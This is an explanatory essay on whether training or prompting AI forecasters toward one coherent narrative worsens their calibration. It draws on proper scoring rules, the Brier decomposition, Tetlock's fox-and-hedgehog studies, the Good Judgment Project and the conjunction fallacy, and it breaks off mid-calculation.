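# Does pressure toward one coherent narrative make AI forecasters worse calibrated?

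## How forecasts are scored, and three meanings of "one coherent narrative"

Large language models now make probabilistic forecasts, which state how likely an event is, for example a 70% chance that inflation will exceed 3% next month. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts who combine many ideas ("foxes") forecast better than experts who apply one big theory ("hedgehogs"). Developers train language models, and users prompt them, to give a clear answer with one consistent explanation, which may push the models toward the hedgehogs' habits. Testing whether that pressure makes their probabilities worse calibrated requires a way of scoring forecasts and some care over what "consistent" means.

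### How a language model produces a forecast

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Developers build one in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples produces a *base model*, which only continues text. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Much of post-training is *reinforcement learning*, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. *Preference training* rewards answers that people prefer, or that a model predicts they would prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, developers can instead check answers and reward correct ones. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps,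 called a *chain of thought*, before they answer.

A forecasting question specifies an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from prediction markets and datasets, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. In the simplest set-up, the model receives only the question and gives a probability. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models this way on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

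Other systems do research first. The agent that Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained in *ALPHABET* searches a news archive that stops at the forecast date, reads articles, runs code to work out things like base rates, and then assigns each outcome a probability. Its forecast can fall short in two ways. The *information gap* is the difference between what the whole archive supports and what the retrieved articles support. The *reporting gap* is the difference between what the retrieved articles support and the probability the agent reports. Favoring one story could widen either gap. An agent might search only for articles that fit the story, or it might read a balanced set and still report too high a probability.

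A model's probability can also be measured in more than one way. The prompt in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) requires exactly one decimal number between 0 and 1, written as text. Researchers who can see the model's token probabilities may instead measure how strongly it favoured the words of its answer. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses both methods. The model writes "Yes" or "No" and rates the likelihood from 1 to 10, and the researchers separately average the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the written number as a separate channel from the token probabilities, which makes sense because the two can disagree. A model can put 95% on the token "Yes" and still write "60%" when asked how likely the event is. Training may change one number without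 changing the other, so a result about token probabilities is weak evidence about written forecasts until someone checks both.

### The Brier score, the log score and honest reporting

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over $N$ questions the score is the average:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - o_t)^2$$

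A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Reversing its sign makes it a penalty too, which is infinite if an event the forecaster called impossible happens.

Both scores reward a forecaster for reporting the probability it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. If a forecaster believes an event is 60% likely, reporting 60% gives an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while reporting 90% gives 0.33 and 100% gives 0.40. Exaggerating raises, and so worsens, the expected score by the square of the gap between the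 reported and believed probabilities.

Other rules that look reasonable lack this property. The zero-one score, as Gneiting and Raftery call it, counts only whether the outcome the forecaster rated more likely came true. A forecaster that believes an outcome is 60% likely expects to be right 60% of the time whether it reports 51%, 60% or 99%. The rule is proper, because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but it isn't strictly proper, because an exaggerated report can score just as well. As Li and colleagues point out, forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same binary prediction. A linear rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it placed on the actual outcome, is worse. If the same forecaster reports $p$, its expected score is 0.6$p$ + 0.4(1 − $p$), which is highest at $p$ = 1, so its best policy is to claim certainty. Training a model on each of these rules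 gives it a different incentive, even if all three seem to reward "being right".

### Calibration and resolution

Suppose 100 questions resolve, 30 of them yes. Forecaster A gives every question a 30% chance of yes. Forecaster B gives a 90% chance to 40 questions, 28 of which resolve yes, and a 5% chance to the other 60, 2 of which resolve yes.

A's forecasts match the frequencies exactly. B's do not: events that B gave 90% happened 70% of the time, and events that B gave 5% happened 3.3% of the time. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) averages these mismatches. Sort the forecasts into groups, and let group $k$ hold $n_k$ forecasts with average probability $p_k$ and observed frequency $f_k$:

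$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|f_k - p_k|$$

A scores 0 and B scores 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.017 = 0.09. By this measure A is the better forecaster, although A's forecasts contain nothing specific to any question. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, illustrates this well-known flaw with a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with 70% confidence. If 70% of the pictures show cats, the classifier's ECE is zero. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* classes calibration errors as improper scores because of this flaw.

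ECE also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Machine-learning studies usually sort answers into equal-width bins by the model's confidence in its top answer. With five bins, B's 90% "yes" answers and 95% "no" answers fall in the same bin. The average confidence in that bin is 93%, and 86% of the answers are right, so B's ECE drops to 0.07 even though its forecasts haven't changed.

The Brier score has room for what ECE leaves out. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

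$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - p_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $\bar{o}$ is the overall frequency of yes outcomes, 0.30 in the example. Reliability is calibration error, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

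| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.016 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.107 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| **Brier score** | **0.21** | **0.1195** |
| Log penalty, averaged | 0.611 | 0.395 |
| Right verdicts | 70% | 86% |

B is worse calibrated but scores much better, so evidence that a forecaster is worse calibrated is not enough to show that it is a worse forecaster. The two proper scores can also differ greatly in how they penalize extreme forecasts. If B had said 0% instead of 5% on the 60 unlikely questions, its Brier score would have risen only from 0.1195 to 0.12, but its log penalty would have become infinite because two of those events happened.

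Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the terms by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened when that forecast was given. B's 90% becomes 70%, and B's 5% becomes 3.3%. Reliability is the amount by which this correction lowers B's Brier score (0.1195 − 0.103). Resolution is how much lower the corrected score is than the score from always forecasting the base rate (0.21 − 0.103). If a researcher puts forecasts with slightly different values into one bin, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

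Poor resolution is a more serious fault than poor reliability. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. After seeing enough of B's record, a forecast user can correct B's 90% to 70%, but no formula can make A's constant 30% distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) adds that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if resolution isn't required. Repairing reliability does require a track record with the same fault, so a model whose overconfidence varies by topic is harder to fix than B.

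The split also matters with real models. Li and colleagues compared forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Opus on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and questions that resolved after June 2025, most of them too late for its training data. The Brier score improved from 0.207 to 0.193 on the newer questions, even though the model could have memorised some of the older answers. Resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, which means the model sorted the newer events less well. But calibration error roughly halved, from 0.023 to 0.012. The uncertainty term also fell, from 0.233 to 0.215, because the newer questions had more lopsided outcomes, which had nothing to do with the forecaster.

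### Too sure, too cautious, or leaning toward yes

Reliability and ECE give the size of a calibration error and discard its direction, because one squares the gap and the other takes its absolute value. The question here is about direction. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses a model that keeps it. The model works in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a scale on which 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2, and it fits a straight line from stated probabilities to observed frequencies:

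$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha \,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

A slope $\alpha$ below 1 means the forecasts are closer to 0% or 100% than the frequencies warrant, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. The intercept $\beta$ measures overall bias. If it is negative, the forecaster generally rates events as too likely.

In that paper's experiment, calibration changed largely independently of accuracy. Three hundred novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They began with a slope of about 0.29, at which a stated 90% corresponds to roughly 65% in reality, ignoring any lean toward one answer. One group then practised with an image classifier that was 94% accurate but whose stated confidence was too low for that accuracy. When tested afterwards without the classifier, this group had a slope of 0.55, at which 90% corresponds to about 77%, and its calibration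 error had fallen by about a third. Its accuracy rose no more than that of the other groups, so its members had mostly learned to give less extreme probabilities.

Forecaster B only partly fits the label "overconfident". The line through B's two groups has a slope of 0.82 and an intercept of −0.95. B's 90% and 5% forecasts were both too high, and most of B's error is a lean toward yes. The difference between this lean and overconfidence matters because explaining why an event will happen could plausibly make a forecaster lean toward that event, whereas a preference for firm answers should push forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

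### Three things "one coherent narrative" can mean

*Decisiveness* means giving one verdict instead of a spread of possibilities. *Narrative coherence* means that the parts of an account fit into one causal story. *Logical consistency* means that a set of forecasts follows the rules of probability. People often ask for all three at once, but a forecast can have any one of them without the other two. An invented example is the question of whether a coalition government will fall by the end of December.

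Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a government will fall, answers "It will fall, 97%" without giving reasons, and then puts its chance of surviving at 12%. The forecaster is decisive, but the two probabilities are inconsistent because they add up to 109%, and there is no story behind the forecast.

Another forecaster explains that the budget vote will split the coalition, that the smaller party will replace its leader over the split, and that the new leader will walk out. The story is coherent. The forecaster gives a 60% chance that the government falls by the end of December, which is not a decisive forecast, and a 65% chance that it falls by the end of October. These probabilities are inconsistent, because the December figure includes every case in which the government falls by October.

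Finally, a forecaster might give 35% for October, 60% for December and 40% for survival. These numbers satisfy the rules. The forecaster reached them by weighing the historical rate at which such coalitions collapse, a reassuring opinion poll and an alarming betting market, without trying to fit them into one story.

Researchers can test logical consistency without waiting for outcomes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* asks models about an event, its complement, and versions of the event with a different threshold. Karger and colleagues pair up questions and ask for the probability of each of the four combinations of answers, which should sum to 1. Passing such a test doesn't show whether a forecaster is overconfident, because 99% and 1% add up to 100% just as 60% and 40% do.

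A forecaster can also tell a single story and report 60%. Suppose the second forecaster thinks the budget vote has a 90% chance of splitting the coalition, that a split has an 85% chance of bringing in a new leader, and that a new leader has an 80% chance of walking out. If no other route to a collapse is worth counting, the forecast is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 61%. The story is coherent and each step is likely, but it still fails about four times in ten. If stories like this come true about 61% of the time, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and considering competing stories would not improve the calibration. A coherent story harms calibration only if the forecaster relies on how well the steps fit together instead of multiplying their probabilities, or forgets routes that the story leaves out.

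Actual prompts mix these demands in different proportions. The forecasting prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) includes the instruction, "Ensure your rationale is well-grounded and coherent." It also calls for a number between 0 and 1, so the model is pressed for narrative coherence but can remain undecided. The prompt in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* requires a "Yes" or "No" as well as a probability, so the model is pressed to be decisive. Comparing models across two such prompts would confound pressure for coherence with pressure for decisiveness.

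### The hypothesis in testable form

If the model, questions and available evidence stay the same, the hypothesis predicts that pressure toward a single account will move the written probabilities away from 50% by more than any gain in resolution justifies. The slope $\alpha$ will then fall. This makes calibration worse for a model that starts at 1, but a model that starts out too cautious, like the image classifier above, becomes better calibrated until $\alpha$ reaches 1. A study that finds more extreme probabilities after training therefore still needs outcome data to show miscalibration.

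The pressures also act on different outputs, and they don't all predict the same thing.

| Pressure | Output it acts on | Predicted movement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training that favours confident answers | Verdict and written probability | Away from 50%, compared with the model before this training | No movement, or movement toward 50% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards only the right verdict | Verdict; the probability goes unscored | Nothing holds the probability in place, so it may drift outward | A slope that stays put |
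| A chain of thought that builds one explanation | Final written probability | Away from 50%, or up toward the event explained | Final forecasts no more extreme than forecasts without the reasoning |
| A demand for logical consistency | The whole set of related probabilities | No particular direction | A regular outward shift |

In the first row, a difference between the base model and the assistant could come from how researchers read the forecasts rather than from the training. They often take a base model's forecast from its token probabilities and an assistant's from its written answer.

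Resolution should be checked in every row. Reasoning toward one explanation may help a model notice which events are likely but also make it too sure of them. In that case, calibration would get worse while the Brier score improved, moving the model from A's position toward B's.

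## What the studies of human forecasters found

The evidence that attachment to one big theory makes people worse forecasters comes mainly from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports a study that lasted about two decades. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that the study had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003 from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical question asked the expert to divide 10 points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, keeping its position or strengthening it. Some accounts of the study give about 28,000 forecasts instead, which is consistent with counting the three ratings on each question as one forecast.

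The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book. They did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, but as a group they barely beat the rule of giving each outcome a 33% chance, which Tetlock compared to a chimp's guessing. They were also overconfident. Tetlock told the radio show Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% confident of an event, it happened about 70% of the time.

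Education, years of experience, access to classified information and whether forecasters were on the left or the right made no significant difference to accuracy. Tetlock found that thinking style correlated most strongly with accuracy.

### How foxes and hedgehogs compared

Tetlock measured experts' thinking style with a questionnaire. The blog post *Quiz* reprints 13 of its items with their weights, rescaled to whole points. On the heaviest item, worth 7 points, experts place themselves between fox and hedgehog. Disliking questions with many possible answers counts 6 points toward the hedgehog end. Believing that a parsimonious explanation of politics is close to being found counts 5, and making important decisions quickly and confidently counts 4.

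The scale therefore mixes narrative coherence with decisiveness. An expert can score at the hedgehog end because of a strong attachment to a theory or a strong dislike of indecision, and Tetlock's total scores don't show which of the two makes forecasts worse. None of the items concerns logical consistency.

Some of Tetlock's other evidence is closer to narrative coherence. According to Dan Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), hedgehogs piled up support for a favoured conclusion and were more likely to write "moreover" than "however". They also called far more things certain or impossible than foxes did. In a passage of the book quoted in *balance foxes and hedgehogs*, arguing "on the one hand, on the other hand" has a correlation of 0.37 with being less overconfident. This correlation is moderate, and it concerns the direction of the calibration error, which a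 general accuracy score would not show.

Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, Tetlock's counterpart to resolution. The post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists scores from the book on a scale where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case | 0.025 |
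| **Foxes** | **0.015** |
| Base rates of the forecast period itself | 0.00 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Equal probabilities ("chimps") | −0.01 |
| **Hedgehogs** | **−0.025** |
| Base rates of the recent past (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

The extrapolation rules predict that each country's recent course will continue. The models in the top row are regressions that predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. They explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20% and the worst hedgehogs explained less than 7%. The two rules based on recent base rates did no better than the hedgehogs. But the best regression beat the foxes by 0.055, more than the 0.04 by which the foxes beat the hedgehogs.

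Tetlock also asked experts for forecasts about regions and subjects outside their own field. Foxes forecast better inside their field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock explained that hedgehogs use their knowledge selectively, to justify more and more extreme predictions. The problem was worst in long-range forecasts, where fewer current facts constrain a theory.

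### How one theory can make an expert too sure

An expert who relies on a theory should allow for the chance that the theory is wrong. Let $M$ be the claim that the theory is right and $x$ the event in question. Then

$$P(x) = P(x \mid M)\,P(M) + P(x \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)$$

When Tetlock analyzed the experts' forecasts, he found that they almost always calculated the odds as though their own theory were certain to be correct. Suppose an expert's theory of the electorate gives a party a 90% chance of winning, and the party would have a 40% chance if the theory were wrong. An expert who makes this error forecasts 90%. If the expert is 70% confident in the theory, the forecast should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. Experts can multiply the probabilities of the steps in a story correctly and still be overconfident, because the steps all assume the same theory.

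Foxes made this mistake too, but they were better at correcting it afterwards. Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved 59% of the required distance after a forecast failed, and hedgehogs moved 19%. After a forecast succeeded, foxes moved 60% and hedgehogs 80%. A fox with equally informative hits and misses would therefore end up about as confident as before, while a hedgehog with the same record would grow more confident in their theory. Some hedgehogs became surer of their position after it had failed.

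### Whether the foxes were merely cautious

Hedgehogs gave more forecasts of 0% and 100%, so foxes may have scored better only because they hedged. Gardner and Tetlock discuss this objection in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) and grant that "chickens" might be a better name for foxes in this context.

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score separates calibration from resolution, also called discrimination. Making every forecast more cautious can improve calibration, as lowering Forecaster B's 90% forecasts to 70% would, but it cannot improve resolution. The foxes led on resolution too, so they must have been better at telling events apart, not just more cautious.

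The foxes' discrimination evidently reflected some knowledge beyond the fact that things usually stay the same, though not much. LeCompte attributes much of the hedgehogs' deficit to predicting change too often, and foxes were likelier to expect modest change or none. If the status quo is the most common of three outcomes, a forecaster who always favours it could earn some discrimination without knowing anything about the particular case. But the model that always favoured the most common outcomes, using base rates from the forecast period itself, scored 0.00 against the foxes' 0.015, even though those rates were known only in hindsight.

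Tetlock also rescored the forecasts in ways that should have favoured hedgehogs:

- *Boldness.* He gave extra credit for extreme forecasts that came true. No reasonable bonus made up for the extreme forecasts that failed.
- *Difficulty.* Adjusting for how hard the questions were raised both groups' scores and left the gap open.
- *Near misses.* Partial credit for forecasts that "almost" came true helped hedgehogs more, because they had more misses to excuse. Only implausibly large credits closed the gap.
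- *Disputed outcomes.* Both groups challenged the official outcomes about equally often, so allowing for the disputes did not help hedgehogs catch up.

Some of the bold forecasts were remarkable successes. In his 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock credited hedgehogs with foreseeing civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But they had also predicted a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, neither of which had happened by then. Gardner and Tetlock call the choice between rare hits and frequent false alarms a value judgment. Deciding how to respond to a warning does depend on values, but that is a weak defence of exaggerating a probability. A government that dreads missing a war can act on a well-calibrated 15%, so forecasters don't need to inflate it to 80%.

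Averaging also made the hedgehogs' forecasts much more accurate. Their average was about as accurate as the foxes' and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. The hedgehogs' biggest errors evidently went in different directions, since the group included believers in many rival theories.

Tetlock's tests did not settle every defence of hedgehogs. The economist John Cochrane argued that hedgehogs understand causes and would do better at conditional forecasts, such as how inflation will change *if* a government adopts a certain policy. Gardner and Tetlock reply that experts are no better at predicting policy changes than at predicting their consequences. This doesn't fully answer Cochrane, because someone can be bad at predicting whether a policy will pass but good at predicting its effects. Their stronger reply is that his claim is hard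 to test, since governments seldom adopt exactly the policy the forecaster had in mind.

### When considering more stories made forecasts worse

Tetlock got poor results when he used scenario exercises, which ask experts to imagine several stories, to counter the overconfidence that a single story may cause.

In one exercise, experts forecast whether Canada would break up, around the time of a Quebec independence referendum. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes summed to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the outcomes into detailed scenarios that combined separatist election results, the referendum vote, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. When the experts rated each scenario, their probabilities summed to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' summed to 2.09.

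In an invented example of how this happens, an expert gives Canada a 10% chance of breaking up and a 90% chance of staying together. The expert then considers four routes to a break-up, which should average 2.5% each to match the original forecast. But each route is a plausible story with named parties and a sequence of events, so 2.5% feels too low and the expert gives each one 10%. Four versions of staying together get 25% each. The break-up scenarios sum to 40% and the others to 100%, for a total of 140%.

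The expert can make the probabilities sum to 1 by dividing each by 1.4. The chance of a break-up is then 29%, nearly three times the original forecast, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. The distortion remains because splitting raised the probability of the unlikely outcome proportionally more than that of the likely one. The foxes in Tetlock's exercise also did not return to their first forecasts after adjusting their probabilities to sum to 1, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

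Adding detail to a scenario inflates probability estimates further. Each added condition can only lower the scenario's actual probability or leave it unchanged, but it may also make the story easier to picture. In the classic example that Gardner and Tetlock give, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people may rate a dam collapse that causes mass drowning in California as more likely than mass drowning in California from any cause.

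Hedgehogs' scores did not change, because they dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories. In this exercise, their attachment to one account protected their logical consistency, while foxes became less consistent because they were open to many accounts. LeCompte describes the evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy as limited, and the harm may depend on the method. A fox making an ordinary forecast weighs considerations against each other to arrive at one number. Here, experts rated each story separately, so the stories were not weighed against each other until the rescaling at the end.

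*Book review* (2006), an early blog review of Tetlock's book, raises the question of whether accuracy declines again among the most foxlike experts. One questionnaire item suggests that it might, because experts score as more foxlike if they agree that they often see so many options that it is confusing.

### Cognitive style in the Good Judgment Project

The next large test was a forecasting tournament launched in 2011 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 volunteers from the Good Judgment Project, a team in the tournament that Tetlock helped to lead. Over two years the volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. They learned how the Brier score works and saw their own scores whenever a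 question closed.

The researchers compared each forecaster's Brier score with other forecasters' scores on the same questions. Lower scores are better, so a negative correlation in this table means that forecasters with more of the trait or behaviour tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question (belief updating) | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
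| Time spent deliberating | −0.30 |
| Abstract reasoning test | −0.23 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Rating oneself closer to a hedgehog | 0.09 |
| Need for closure | 0.03 |

The fox-hedgehog correlation is in the direction expected from Tetlock's book, but at 0.09 it accounts for less than 1% of the differences in accuracy, and Mellers and colleagues do not count it as significant. The only measure of thinking style they do count as significant is *actively open-minded thinking*, the tendency to weigh evidence without favouring one's existing beliefs. In Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class II* (2015), Tetlock called this trait close to being foxlike. Its correlation with accuracy was hardly stronger, and it stopped being a predictor when the researchers added intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork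 to the same regression. It regained a small effect in their fuller model.

Several features of the study weaken this evidence against the original finding. The project replaced Tetlock's long questionnaire with a single question about whether the forecaster was more of a fox or a hedgehog. The scale for that question is unclear, because the paper describes five possible answers but reports values as high as 6. The volunteers were also unusually open-minded, averaging 5.91 out of 7 on the open-mindedness scale, and a trait can't explain many differences among people who hardly differ in it. Finally, the study analysed Brier scores and did not report calibration separately, so hedgehogs might have been more overconfident than foxes without the difference showing up clearly in their overall scores.

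Forecasters' behavior mattered more than how they described themselves. Those who frequently revised their forecasts did much better, partly because later forecasts can use later news; the advantage disappeared when the researchers scored only first forecasts. Self-described foxes did not revise noticeably more often than hedgehogs (the correlation was 0.02), even though frequent revision seems foxlike. Open-mindedness may also help. In the three studies reported in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, open-minded people made better estimates because they gathered more information first. In the terms used earlier for AI agents, they narrowed the information gap, which is different from reporting the right probability given what one has read.

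In its first year, the project also tried a gentler form of the scenario exercise, training some forecasters to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid overconfidence. According to *Better forecasting*, this training also taught them that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, which guards against the error Tetlock's foxes made. The researchers dropped it after a year because training in probabilistic reasoning, which taught forecasters to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, worked better. That doesn't mean the scenario training did any harm.

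### The counter-case of AI progress

Forecasts about AI itself are some evidence against adopting the foxes' habits. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders, who could be seen as hedgehogs with one big theory about AI, were only slightly too optimistic.

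Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to manage tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

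Todd's explanation of these errors sounds foxlike. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to the old one. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two. The faster trend lasted, so these forecasts repeatedly underestimated progress.

But those questions were not independent tests. Benchmark scores, task lengths and company revenues all depended largely on the same trend, so a forecaster who misjudged it would miss many of the questions together. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the faster trend a 30% chance and the slower one 70% would be badly wrong on the whole set three times in ten. If progress had slowed in 2025 instead, the superforecasters would have looked more accurate than the company leaders on nearly every question. Tetlock's study covered many countries, subjects and ideologies,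 which made it much harder for one lucky theory to make a whole group look accurate.

Checks on other periods don't show that forecasters were consistently too cautious. For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%), but 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Six years after 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts about right. Muehlhauser (2016) began a review of older predictions from the opposite complaint, that people had repeatedly over-hyped AI. Trusting one trend also didn't work as well in other subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a well-known set of predictions for 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had held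 up, while most of the political and cultural ones hadn't.

The AI case shows that a cautious forecast can be systematically wrong. It also shows that knowing the subject helps when a strong trend drives it, since AI experts beat people who were better forecasters overall. It can't show that committing to one theory generally improves forecasts, because nobody could have known beforehand that this theory would be right. Todd mostly compares central estimates with outcomes, so we can learn little from the record about whether anyone's 80% forecasts came true 80% of the time.

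### What would have to hold for a trained model

Tetlock observed forecasters' thinking styles rather than assigning them. People who love a single theory may also read less widely or care more about their reputations, and either could be the real cause of their errors. Training a model to give one firm account changes the style directly, so Tetlock's result predicts harm only if the style itself causes overconfidence. Psychologists have tested this more directly by asking people to explain an outcome and then measuring their confidence.

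The model's explanation must also be related to its probability. An expert who writes "moreover" five times has probably been thinking of reasons for a single conclusion, but a model might learn to write in a hedgehog's tone without changing its probabilities. Researchers can test this by asking for different kinds of explanation, with the same question and evidence, and checking whether the probability changes.

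Rewards matter as well. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the media favour confident people with a powerful narrative, and his experts worked in a profession subject to that preference. The Good Judgment volunteers received constant feedback from a proper scoring rule, and thinking style hardly mattered among them. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the feedback made the difference, but the contrast suggests that the analogy will fit better for a model trained to please readers than for one trained on Brier scores. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, so their training has not prevented accuracy, though this does not show how it has affected calibration.

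Where the analogy between human hedgehogs and AI forecasters holds, it may understate the problem. Human hedgehogs believed different theories, so averaging their forecasts cancelled much of the error. Averaging may cancel less of it for copies of one model, because they share the same training and may all tend toward the same narrative.

Tetlock's most distinctive finding was that hedgehogs did worse in the fields they knew best, because they used what they knew to build a stronger case for the same conclusion. Researchers can test for the same fault in a model trained or prompted to give one account by giving it more relevant articles. If it has the fault, its probabilities should become more extreme without a matching gain in resolution, especially on long-range questions. If its calibration improves instead, it is not behaving like the hedgehogs, even if its prose is decisive.

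## How building one explanation raises confidence

To test whether a single story makes people overconfident, psychologists have given some participants a story, or asked them to write one, and compared their probabilities with those of the other participants. The effect is clear in people, but similar tests on language models have had more mixed results.

### When extra detail makes an event seem likelier

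People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they rate a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts, although $P(A \text{ and } B)$ can never exceed $P(A)$. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found it among 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of that suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together.

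Different people answered the two versions, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route the first group had overlooked. In that case the 0.14% was too low, and the story helped. But a reminder can't explain errors by people who saw both versions. Tversky and Kahneman described a Mr. F., a random member of a health survey, to 115 students. They asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr. G., only 29% made the mistake. Much of the error therefore came from the causal link, since being over 55 helps to explain a heart attack only if both are true of the same man.

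Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are to occur together. For example, an invasion of Poland would probably have led to a break in relations. That high conditional probability raises people's estimate that both events would happen, even though the invasion itself was unlikely.

Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that this and other biases can disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking "How many men out of 100" makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. The objection limits how general the fallacy is, but it is less reassuring for forecasters, because someone predicting a break between two superpowers doesn't have a hundred similar cases to count.

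Any forecast that rests on a sequence of events invites the same mistake. Suppose a story has five steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that everything happens as told is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

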